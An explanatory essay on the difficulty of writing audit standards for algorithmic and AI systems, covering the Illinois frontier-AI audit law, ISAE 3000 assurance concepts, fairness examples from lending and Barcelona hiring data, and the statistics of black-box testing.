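# Why it is hard to write audit standards for algorithmic systems

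## What an audit standard has to specify

An algorithmic audit examines an automated system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, and reports on whether it meets some requirement. The system might be a formula that scores loan applicants, a program that ranks job candidates, or a large language model that people use for thousands of purposes. An audit standard specifies what the auditor should examine, what to compare it with, how much evidence to gather and how to word the conclusion. Without a standard, two competent auditors can examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions, and readers have no way to tell which report to believe. Accountants have had standards for auditing company accounts for decades. Experts and officials are still working out standards for algorithmic systems, and some legislators have acted before those standards are finished.

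On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It made Illinois the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, as the law firm DLA Piper noted in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From January 1, 2028, the Act requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies with yearly revenues above $500 million that train the most capable general-purpose models (the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations).

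### The Illinois audit clause

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The clause doesn't name a document that sets out these standards, and the Act's list of definitions doesn't include the phrase. The law firm Cooley passed the phrase on to its clients almost unchanged.

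In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is a technical term for the rules on auditing financial statements. Taken literally, the clause directs the auditor of a frontier developer to those rules. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes their international counterpart. Under its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the IAASB's own standards for financial audits do not apply to other assurance work, though an auditor may borrow ideas about process from them.

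ISAE 3000 is the closest thing to a ready-made standard. It governs assurance engagements on anything other than historical financial information. In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence and states a conclusion so that other people can have more confidence in what an organisation reports or does. The IAASB lists compliance with a law among the standard's uses, so an auditor could plausibly do the Illinois work under it. But it is a general standard for how auditors work and contains nothing about AI.

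For AI, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, counted only one generally recognised framework as of October 2026, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. It advises organisations on managing risk but gives auditors no procedure. A Chicago Tribune column that Bramwell (2026) republished as *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* said the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist". California passed two laws in September 2026 that may fill part of the gap. SB 813, according to the California State Senate, sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verifiers and convenes working groups to help identify AI safety standards. AB 1405, CIO Dive reported, creates a state registry of AI auditors,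 with rules on their independence and integrity.

Drafting the clause this way means the legislature does not have to amend the Act each time audit practice improves, and the profession has until 2028 to organise itself. But the clause only works once there is an audit practice for people to accept.

The Act also limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, although Cooley told its clients that the auditor checks compliance with the whole Act. Section 10 is mostly about the developer's "frontier AI framework", a published document on how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours is in section 15, so the audit does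 not cover it.

### The parts of a standard

A complete audit standard has six parts. The Illinois Act makes a useful specimen because it supplies some of them and omits others.

| Part | What it settles | In the Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Audited system | What the conclusion covers | The developer's compliance with section 10 |
| Criteria | What the auditor compares it with | Ten topics for the framework, plus disclosure duties; the developer sets its own risk thresholds |
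| Evidence | What the auditor may see, and how much is enough | "All materials reasonably necessary"; no rule on how much is enough |
| Level of assurance | How confident the auditor must be | Nothing |
| Form of conclusion | How the auditor words the result | Whether the developer has "substantially complied", with any material deviations |
| Period of validity | How long the conclusion holds | A new audit each year; no re-audit trigger, meaning a change in the system that ends an earlier conclusion |

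ISAE 3000 distinguishes the sufficiency of evidence, which is its quantity, from its appropriateness, which is its quality. The auditor must also keep a file from which an experienced outsider could work out what the audit team did, what it found and why it reached its conclusion. In Illinois, the Act allows a developer to restrict the auditor's note taking and copying, forbid the removal of materials, and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. There are good reasons for these restrictions, since the materials may include trade secrets and security details that an attacker would want. But an auditor who accepts all the restrictions may struggle to assemble the required file.

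The level of assurance is easier to overlook, because it takes up only a sentence or two of the finished report. The IAASB distinguishes two levels. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion that the company has complied with the law in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk of being wrong, and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company has not complied.

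For limited assurance, the auditor may rely mostly on asking staff questions and looking for odd patterns in the figures. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must also study the relevant internal controls, which are the checks an organisation runs on itself, and must go beyond interviews to establish that staff have put them in place. At a frontier developer, limited assurance might involve asking the safety team whether it ran the required tests before a release, while reasonable assurance might involve obtaining the logs and rerunning a sample of the tests.

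According to the IAASB, auditors cannot ordinarily quantify either level of assurance. Limited assurance covers a wide range, from a level that raises readers' confidence by a clearly more than inconsequential amount to one just below reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance is still not certainty, because auditors test samples, the controls they rely on can fail, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Auditors decide how much evidence is enough using professional judgement, which draws on experience with similar engagements. The first Illinois auditors will have little such experience, because frontier developers have no history of audits under a law like this one. The closest precedents are probably the independent audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

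The Act specifies neither level of assurance. It requires a signed statement on whether the developer has substantially complied, which looks like a positive opinion and would therefore imply reasonable assurance, but an auditor could read it otherwise. Two firms could therefore do very different amounts of work and sign reports that look alike. The Act partly reduces this problem by requiring each report to describe its methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, so a patient reader could compare the two reports.

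A standard also has to specify what an auditor writes when a clean conclusion isn't possible. ISAE 3000 provides three modified conclusions. In a *qualified* conclusion, the auditor accepts the subject "except for" a stated matter. In an *adverse* conclusion, the auditor rejects it because the errors are both material and pervasive. In a *disclaimer*, the auditor declines to conclude, for example because the developer withheld something essential. An auditor who agreed to give reasonable assurance and then could not get the evidence may not simply switch to limited assurance. This rule will matter wherever a system turns out to be harder to examine than expected.

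As for how long an audit stays valid, an auditor who reports on a process ordinarily draws a conclusion only about the period examined, not the future. The IAASB suggests warning readers where they might assume otherwise, because conditions change and compliance can slip. Illinois bases the timing of audits on the calendar alone. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial, and the audit clause does not require a new audit after such a change.

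### Rules for the auditor and rules for the audited

Some rules in an audit standard apply to the system or organisation being audited, such as a maximum error rate or a requirement to assess risks before release. Others apply to the auditor, who must be independent and competent, gather enough evidence, and keep records. ISAE 3000 consists almost entirely of rules for the auditor, so the criteria for judging the system or organisation must come from elsewhere. Accountants also separate the two kinds of rules, with auditing standards for the auditor and accounting standards for the company.

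CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported two objections to the bill, one of which concerned the rules for auditors. On May 13 the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators could fix that by amendment. The enacted text requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It also forbids financial interests between auditor and developer, and payment that depends on the result.

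A week after Curran spoke, when amendments had already been proposed, Ninia Linero of the technology trade group TechNet told a committee that the state would still be asking private parties for "highly subjective determinations". TechNet's members have an interest in avoiding audits, but her point does not depend on that. It is about the criteria, and hiring a better qualified auditor would not make vague criteria clearer. DLA Piper found a small example in the final text of the Act, which requires the auditor to assess the developer's "internal controls" in detail but does not define them or give a benchmark for good ones.

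### Five tests for a criterion

ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to check, before accepting the work, that the criteria have five characteristics. The examples below are invented, but each resembles a requirement that somebody might well propose for an algorithmic system.

- **Relevance.** The results must help the intended users of the report to make decisions. Suppose that a standard requires a program for screening job applications to score 90% on a general-knowledge quiz. An employer who wants to know whether the program picks out suitable applicants learns next to nothing from a pass.
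- **Completeness.** The criteria must not omit factors that could reasonably affect those decisions. Take a rule that a face-recognition system must identify 99% of photographs correctly. If the system is right on 99.5% of photographs of a group that makes up 95% of the test, and on only 90% of photographs of everyone else, it scores just over 99% and passes. People in the smaller group face an error rate twenty times as high, and the criterion hides it.
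- **Reliability.** Different auditors in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent results. "The chatbot must withstand a determined attempt by experts to extract dangerous instructions" fails here. One audit team may give up after a day, and another may have better experts and a month to spend.
- **Neutrality.** The criteria must produce information free from bias. A rule that a new model must do at least as well as the old one on test cases of the developer's choosing lets the developer choose cases where it does.
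- **Understandability.** The intended users must be able to understand the result. A standard for tenant-screening software might cap the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the scores of two ethnic groups at 0.05. Any two statisticians with the same data and method would agree on the figure. A rejected tenant, or a city councillor, could not tell from it whether the software turns away a few more people from one group or a great many.

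A criterion can pass some of these tests and fail others, and fixing one failure can make another worse. For example, adding subgroups and measures makes the face-recognition rule more complete but the report harder to read. How much weight each characteristic deserves in a particular engagement is again a matter of judgement. But vague descriptions of expectations do not count as criteria, so "the system shall be fair" does not qualify unless someone specifies what fairness means. A criterion that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance, so lowering the level of assurance does not solve the problem.

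When the criterion is a law, auditors may presume it is suitable unless something indicates otherwise. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests checking this by asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under the law. If they could, the law is probably too vague to use by itself.

Section 10 of the Illinois Act passes this check on some questions, such as whether a developer has published a framework that covers all ten topics. It is much less specific about the thresholds for catastrophic risk. Suppose one developer treats a model as dangerous once it gives a novice any measurable help in making a pathogen, while another waits until a model could guide the novice through the whole process. If each developer describes its threshold and applies it, both comply, even though the same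 model could count as dangerous at one company and acceptable at the other.

ICAEW's remedy for a vague law is for the company's management to write down how it has applied the law and why. The auditor then uses the law and that document together as the criteria. In Illinois, the developer's framework can serve as that document, but this means the developer writes part of the criteria it is audited against. An auditor can then conclude that the developer does what its framework commits it to do, which is useful because it is easy to publish commitments that nobody checks. The auditor cannot conclude from this that the commitments are strict enough. The IAASB directs auditors to consider who selected the criteria and how much room there is for bias in applying them. It also regards an engagement as more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria. State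 officials and the public, who will read the Illinois reports, have no formal role in setting the thresholds.

Even well-known management standards have to be made more specific before they can serve as criteria for assurance. ICAEW's example is ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. An organisation can adopt it and an auditor will recognise it, but someone still has to convert it into specific control objectives for that organisation. An auditor would face the same task when checking how an Illinois developer protects its model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy the model.

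### What a financial auditor starts with

Others have settled most of these matters before a financial auditor starts work. The criteria are accounting rules such as the International Financial Reporting Standards. The IAASB settles several more matters by defining historical financial information as information in financial terms about a particular entity, drawn mainly from that entity's accounting system and concerning past events or conditions.

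Financial errors are all measured in money, so an auditor who finds a $2 million error in the stock and a $3 million error in the unpaid invoices can add them up. The auditor can then compare the total with the year's profit to judge whether it is material, meaning large enough to affect a reader's decisions. ISAE 3000 requires the same kind of judgement about errors, both individually and together. But one missing risk assessment and four successful attempts to get a model to explain a poison have no common unit, so the auditor of an AI developer has to defend each judgement about materiality separately.

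Records also help financial auditors. A company's books list each payment, and the auditor can ask to see the bank's matching entry. The reporting period has ended, so the events in it will not change during the audit. AI developers have records of training runs, tests and decisions, but no general rule specifies which ones they must keep or in what form, and outsiders rarely have a second copy.

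Financial audits still require judgement. Someone has to estimate how many borrowers will default or what a lawsuit will cost, and the auditor has to decide whether the estimate is reasonable. Cooley distinguishes AI audits from more familiar ones partly by their dependence on complex judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. That seems right as a difference of degree, but treating it as a difference of kind would understate how much judgement financial audits require.

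Financial audits also fail. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed as a result. The Transparency Coalition cites the case to show how much an auditor risks with each signature, and hopes for the same discipline among AI auditors. But Arthur Andersen had a reputation to lose, as well as accounting rules, a common unit, records and a reporting period, and it still approved the accounts. Fixed criteria do not guarantee a correct audit, though they allow others to show where the auditor was wrong.

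An audit standard has to specify the audited system, the evidence, the period of validity and the criteria, and each is harder to specify for an algorithmic system, for a different reason. The *audited system* is hard to define because it is complex. What people call "the model" may depend on its data, filters, settings, other software and users, and the standard has to specify which of these the conclusion covers. The *evidence* is limited because the system is opaque. An auditor may read every document the developer holds and still be unable to tell why the model behaves as it does, which limits the level of assurance anyone can honestly give. The *period of validity* is hard to set because the developer can alter the system the day after the auditor signs. The *criteria* depend on context. An error rate that is acceptable in a program that recommends films could be intolerable in one that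 decides which patients a doctor sees first.

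## Deciding what counts as the system

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. The lender buys her credit file from a data bureau and scores it with a model licensed from a software vendor. The lender has set a cut-off of 660. Its software approves applicants who reach it and rejects those far below it, while a loan officer decides the near misses. Rejected applicants can appeal to a second officer.

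An auditor has to report whether a lender's "system" treats two groups of applicants, A and B, alike. The auditor divides group B's approval rate by group A's, and the system fails if the result is below 0.80. That threshold comes from 1978 US hiring guidelines, and Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, used it to audit a public employment agency in Barcelona. In the invented results below, each group has 1,000 applicants with a score. The lender also turned away 50 people in group A and 250 in group B without scoring them because they had no credit file.

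| What the auditor includes | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, at the vendor's suggested cut-off of 600 | 60.0% | 57.0% | 0.95 |
| The model, at the lender's cut-off of 660 | 40.0% | 31.0% | 0.78 |
| The same, plus the loan officer | 42.0% | 36.0% | 0.86 |
| The same, plus appeals | 47.0% | 37.0% | 0.79 |
| The same, plus people with no credit file | 44.8% | 29.6% | 0.66 |

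The lender would pass an audit of the model alone, or of the model and the loan officer's decisions together, but would fail an audit of the complete decision, which includes appeals. The officer approved more applicants from group B who had narrowly missed the model's cutoff, but group A then won most of the appeals. Each row is accurate, so if a standard requires an audit of "the system" without defining it, the lender can choose the row it prefers.

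An auditor could also treat the organisation as the system, and check whether the lender tested the vendor's model before buying it, recorded why it chose 660, and told rejected applicants how to appeal. A lender could do all of this and still end up at 0.66, while another with no records could reach 0.95 by luck.

Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, distinguish audits of an AI system from audits of the internal controls around it. They warn that the result will disappoint someone unless the parties agree beforehand which one they want. Even if they choose to audit the system, the parties can still disagree about what it includes. For a hiring tool, the paper's list includes the trained model, its training data, the database, the servers and the cameras that record interviews.

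*AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) sets out a practical case for auditing the organisation: AI systems differ so much between industries that a common technical or performance standard may be impractical. But an applicant can't learn from an audit of the lender's paperwork whether the lender treated her fairly.

### The Barcelona audit

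Galdón-Clavell's audit shows the same problem in real data. Analysts at the agency, Barcelona Activa, search a vendor's platform for candidates and send shortlists to employers. She followed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022 through seven stages. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The stages in between looked worse. For jobs with mid-level salaries, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. For full-time jobs, the ratio was 0.758. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, did not appear in the data. Perhaps they never registered, or searches excluded them, or someone removed their records.

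The reassuring hiring figure already reflects the choices of analysts and employers, so this isn't quite the contrast between auditing a model and auditing a whole pipeline that Galdón-Clavell presents. The figure is also uncertain because the agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after it hands over a shortlist. The better lesson is probably that a wide boundary can hide as much as a narrow one if the auditor measures only at the end of the pipeline. A standard therefore has to specify where to measure as well as the system's outer boundary.

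Even then, the auditor may not learn the cause of a gap. Galdón-Clavell could not tell how much of each gap came from the platform, the analysts or the pool of candidates, and the data included no information on qualifications.

### Fair parts and unfair wholes

An auditor cannot certify that a system is fair by certifying each component separately. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that a system can be unfair even when each of its components is fair on its own.

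One of their examples fits lending well. Everyone in group B is a middling risk, and a lender approves each of them with probability 0.75. Half of group A are strong applicants whom the lender always approves, and the other half are weak ones whom it approves with probability 0.5. Both groups average 75%, so the lender has perfect parity. Now let everyone apply to two lenders that use the same rule and decide independently. The chance of getting at least one loan is:

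- **Group B:** 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375.
- **Group A:** 1 for the strong half and 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 for the weak half, which averages 0.875.

People in group A are twice as likely to end up with no loan (12.5% against 6.25%), although each lender would pass if audited separately.

Dwork and Ilvento regard this case as partly a technicality of comparing averages, because the second lender has brought all the applicants' chances closer together. But they prove a similar result for a stricter definition, *individual fairness*, under which two people's chances may differ by no more than their qualifications do. If two applicants' qualifications differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a lender that approves them with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 complies. With two such lenders, their chances of getting at least one loan are 0.51 and 0.36, and the gap of 0.15 breaks the rule. With ten lenders, the gap shrinks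 to about 0.08, which meets the rule again.

An auditor of one lender has no access to its competitors, so a standard can hardly require the auditor to assess the whole market. But a lender that uses a second model to reconsider every applicant the first one rejects is mathematically equivalent to two lenders, so the same structure can exist inside one firm.

The theorem shows that fair components can form an unfair system, not that they usually do. Dwork and Ilvento also identify safe combinations. If a set of lenders is fair in this sense and gives everyone at least an even chance of a loan, adding another lender that meets both conditions keeps the set fair. Components that look unfair can also form a fair system. So testing only the components doesn't justify either a clean or an adverse conclusion about the whole system.

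### Agents that call tools and other models

The problem extends beyond fairness. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, acts through a tool such as email or a database, looks at the result and repeats. Suppose the lender replaces its loan officer with one. The lender permits the agent to read an applicant's file, summarise it and email an outside valuer about the car, but together these actions could disclose her medical debts to the valuer. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general difficulty that every step can be safe on its own while the plan as a whole breaks the policy.

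Checking only the final answer doesn't remove the need to decide what counts as the system. *AgentAudit* (2026) points out that a correct answer can hide a failed component, and that a wrong one can come from the planner, the tools, the memory or the language model. It proposes recording the entire run and scoring each component separately, which at least shows the auditor where to look.

The boundary of a system becomes hard to draw when agents work with other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, advises organisations to test all the agents together in a controlled environment, over many rounds, and to inject faults such as corrupted messages. But it calls defining the system's boundaries "non-trivial", because the agents and the links between them may change during use.

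The number of situations to test grows exponentially with the number of agents in the system. If each of ten agents can be in four states, the group has 4¹⁰ possible states, which is more than a million. Testers also have to repeat each run, because the same starting point can lead to different results.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) examined three safety benchmarks for agents, across 12 environments and eight language models, and found that they missed more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) traces some failures to the way agents share context and cross each other's permissions. A standard that covers only the language model would miss those failures, so the audited system has to include at least the agent's tools, its permissions, any other agents it works with, and the harness, which is the software that turns the model's output into actions.

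### The arithmetic of coverage

Even when everyone agrees on the boundary, an auditor can't test every kind of case. Suppose a standard requires the lender's auditor to check approval rates for every combination of five attributes, such as age, ethnicity, region, income and type of employment, with four values each. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 subgroups. At 100 cases per subgroup, the auditor needs 102,400 cases. A sixth attribute with four values raises this to 409,600.

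These figures are optimistic, because they assume applicants are spread evenly across the subgroups. If a combination fits only one applicant in 50,000, the lender needs five million applications before the auditor can expect to see 100 such people.

With only a hundred cases and an approval rate of around 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points in each direction. If the auditor tests all 1,024 subgroups at the usual 5% level of significance, about 51 will look unfair by chance even if the lender treats everyone identically.

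The same limit applied to the Barcelona data. Only 285 of its nearly half a million entries belonged to non-binary candidates. Analysts shortlisted ten of these, or 3.51%, compared with 11.89% of men's entries. Galdón-Clavell reported the gap as indicative rather than conclusive, and left out combinations of attributes that fell below a minimum size.

A less demanding standard could require tests of only each attribute and each pair of attributes. Five attributes with four categories each make ten pairs with 16 combinations each, or 160 subgroups. Because every applicant falls into one subgroup for each pair, 1,600 evenly spread cases are enough to put 100 in each subgroup.

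An audit that checks only pairs of attributes can miss disparities that appear in larger combinations. Suppose applicants have three yes-or-no attributes, and a lender approves 80% of those with an even number of yeses and 40% of those with an odd number. If every combination of the three attributes is equally common, the approval rate is exactly 60% for every combination of two, so the auditor finds no disparity.

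Another option is to require tests for subgroups that someone has reason to worry about, and to make the auditor list the combinations that nobody tested. This costs less and makes the audit's gaps clearer, but it depends on knowing which subgroups to test and having data on them. Dwork and Ilvento describe how an employer could show job advertisements to men and women at equal rates while hardly reaching mothers, because sellers of household goods outbid it for mothers' attention. The employer may not be allowed to collect data on who is a parent.

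A standard can draw the system's boundary around a decision rather than a piece of software. In the loan example, the system would include everything from the application to the outcome of any appeal. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) recommend similarly precise audit questions, such as whether an advertising platform violates specific provisions of the Fair Housing Act rather than whether it is biased.

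A precisely defined audit question is risky if the auditee chooses it. Raji and colleagues describe a voluntary audit of the hiring software vendor HireVue in which the auditor reviewed the documentation for just one of the company's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. The standard should therefore set the scope, as New York City's law on hiring tools tries to do, and require auditors to report what falls outside it.

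### Who holds the evidence

In the loan example, the bureau knows where the credit file came from, and the vendor knows how it trained the model. A consultant may have connected the model to the lender's software. The lender has the cut-off, the officers' notes and the appeals. If the woman's file contains someone else's unpaid debt, all four firms may have done what their contracts required, but none can reconstruct the mistake alone.

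In Barcelona, the vendor gave neither the agency nor the auditor its matching logic or any results of its own fairness tests. The agency also kept no record of the keywords or filters its analysts used, so access to the vendor's software would have explained only part of the result.

The law can make one organisation responsible for monitoring a system when another holds much of the relevant data. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor how those systems perform after release. But Galdón-Clavell notes that much of the relevant information about hiring arises inside the organisation that uses the system, not the one that built it.

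Ema and colleagues suggest that if a vendor runs the important controls, the auditor should treat the vendor as a *service organisation* and include those controls in the audit. Accountants already do something similar with SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor gives an opinion on a service organisation's controls over matters such as security. Customers can rely on the report instead of each sending in their own auditors. But an auditor cannot tell from a report on the vendor's controls how the model behaves with one lender's applicants, cut-off and officers, because of the results Dwork and Ilvento proved.

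The chain may also be longer than it first appears, because vendors hire subcontractors and use software libraries maintained by outsiders. Ema and colleagues point out that contracts may stop an auditor from following the chain, and that nobody may have agreed who pays. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that documentation tends to be poor, especially for datasets from outside vendors. So even an auditor who gets access may find little to read. Reid and colleagues observe that when organisations each run their own agents, each holds separate logs, which do not fit together by default.

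A standard can at least make these gaps visible. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, begin with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to build a system to monitoring it in use. Their assessor then gives the entire system one of four grades, the lowest being "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". If a vendor did not provide the necessary information, the assessor would record that in the grade.

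The evidence for this method is still limited. Kim and colleagues tried it on two systems, one of which the owner had already shut down, and interviewed six experts. A single grade also doesn't show which part of the system led to it.

### The comparison with aircraft and banks

People audit aircraft and banks, which are also complicated. Complexity seems to be manageable once somebody has set the system's boundary and can make everyone inside it open their records. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, transport and health, and found that nearly all had specific standards that helped to set the scope, and all gave auditors some access to confidential information. Systems that cross borders can be manageable too. Reid and colleagues note that a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet it is routine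 because the International Civil Aviation Organization provides a shared framework.

The comparison with aircraft fails for two reasons. An airliner has an approved design, and one company is responsible for that design even though thousands of suppliers make the parts. Nobody has that role for the car loan. A scoring model can also work well for most applicants and badly for a few, so the lender's auditor has 1,024 subgroups to check. The aircraft inspector has no equivalent task, because a wing that holds for one passenger holds for all of them.

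Banking is a closer comparison, since the loan could come from a bank. US regulators have had guidance on the risks of banks' models since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance in April and applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has a separate section on products from vendors and other third parties. Bank examiners can look at the whole institution, so they can follow a loan from the credit file to the appeal, whatever the bank calls "the system". An auditor the lender hires to examine one product does not have that power.

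Even in banking, the established principles for model risk don't cover the hardest systems. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, says they apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic. It has issued a separate framework for examiners, meant mainly for generative and agentic systems. In it, the OCC suggests rating each use by its possible consequences rather than its technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can start payments may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts documents. This is a sensible way to decide which uses to examine most closely, and it doesn't require measuring complexity. But it leaves much to the judgement of examiners, who already have authority over the bank.

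The comparison therefore holds fairly well for a conventional scoring model inside a supervised bank. It is weakest for agents that deal with strangers' agents on the open internet. Reid and colleagues describe that setting as having no central authority over all the participants, so there is none to decide where the audited system ends.

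## What testing from the outside can establish

Once a standard defines what the audited system includes, the auditor needs evidence of how that system behaves. Many auditors have *black-box access*, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs. Whether a standard can improve this access depends partly on why the system is opaque.

*How the machine thinks* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, gives three reasons why systems such as spam filters and credit scoring can be opaque. The owner may keep the system secret, as the vendor in Barcelona did with its matching logic. People may not know how to read code, so publishing it would not help them. And machine-learning systems are hard to interpret, even for someone who has the code and can read it, because of how the algorithms work and the scale at which they run.

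A standard can remove secrecy for the auditor by granting access, but the kind of access matters. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

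A rule granting access does not give auditors technical literacy, so a standard also needs a rule about who may do the audit. Chiodo wants the audit team to include a counterpart for each role on the development team. Neither rule makes machine learning itself easier to interpret. *White-box access*, the right to inspect a model's weights and internal computations, may help auditors interpret a model, but they still have to make sense of what they find.

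Testers can find serious faults without understanding their cause. According to Raji and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

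A single wrong answer proves that a system can fail. But Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that an auditor would have to try every possible input to prove that a system never fails.

### What a clean test record proves

An auditor who finds no failures in *n* independent tests can still put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the system's failure rate. If the system fails on a proportion *p* of inputs, the chance that all *n* tests come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who read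 that an operation has had no complications, provided the sample has more than 30 patients.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that a system fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. If people use the system ten million times a day, it could still fail up to about 10,000 times a day.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at ten million uses |
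|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures may be much lower or even zero. This makes "no failures in 3,000 tests" a harsh pass mark. A system that fails once in 2,000 uses fails half as often as the limit allows, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in the test. Even a system that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows would miss the pass mark about a quarter of the time.

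The rule is also easy to exploit. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of a clean record. If its developer commissions 20 separate audits and publishes only the best, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be clean. A standard therefore has to set the number of tests in advance and require the auditor to report every run.

Some statisticians object to relying on the upper limit alone. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who adopt it to be cautious may make worse decisions, and advises them to use everything else they know about the event. An auditor might know, for example, how often the previous version of a model failed. But auditors can disagree about how to use such knowledge, and even about how to represent having none. Two common ways of representing ignorance give average failure rates of about one in 3,000 and one in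 6,000 after the same 3,000 clean tests. The upper limit is cruder, but it suits an audit standard better in one respect, because any two auditors will get the same answer.

### When the tests do not resemble real use

The 3/*n* formula assumes that the tests are independent and that the auditor drew them from real use. Suppose an auditor writes 300 questions and has a program turn each one into ten differently worded versions. If the system handles all ten versions of a question alike, the auditor has 300 independent tests, not 3,000. The limit rises to one failure in 100 uses, or 100,000 a day.

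Language models can answer the same question differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeated fixed prompts and found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's answers as predictable as possible. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 5.5% of the time, an auditor who tries it once has a 94.5% chance of missing the failure, and an auditor who tries it ten times has a 57% chance. It takes 53 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer at least once. So a standard has to specify how many times to repeat each prompt as well as how many prompts to use.

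Invented test questions may also differ from the ones people ask. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a benchmark called RealityTest to check whether AI systems disclose that they are AI. In tests of 17 text models and six speech models, the wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. According to UK AISI, only 31% of people ask about identity directly when the situation is ambiguous, and people's questions are far more diverse than machine-generated ones. An auditor who relied on machine-written questions could therefore produce a precise measure of disclosure that doesn't match what users experience.

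A random sample of real use solves this problem but reveals little about rare inputs. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to people who take one unusual combination of drugs, and these people account for one in 100,000 uses. At ten million uses a day, the chatbot would give 100 dangerous answers daily. An auditor who runs 3,000 random tests has a 3% chance of including at least one such case. The limit of one in 1,000 is still correct, but it is an average over all users, and these failures all affect the few people who take that combination.

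Attackers undermine the calculation more seriously, because they do not pick inputs at random. If one prompt in a million gets past a safeguard, 3,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly or post it online, and the failure rate then depends on how many people copy it. The calculation also doesn't cover new uses. If a hospital starts using a chatbot next month, a sample of this month's conversations can't show how it will handle the hospital's patients.

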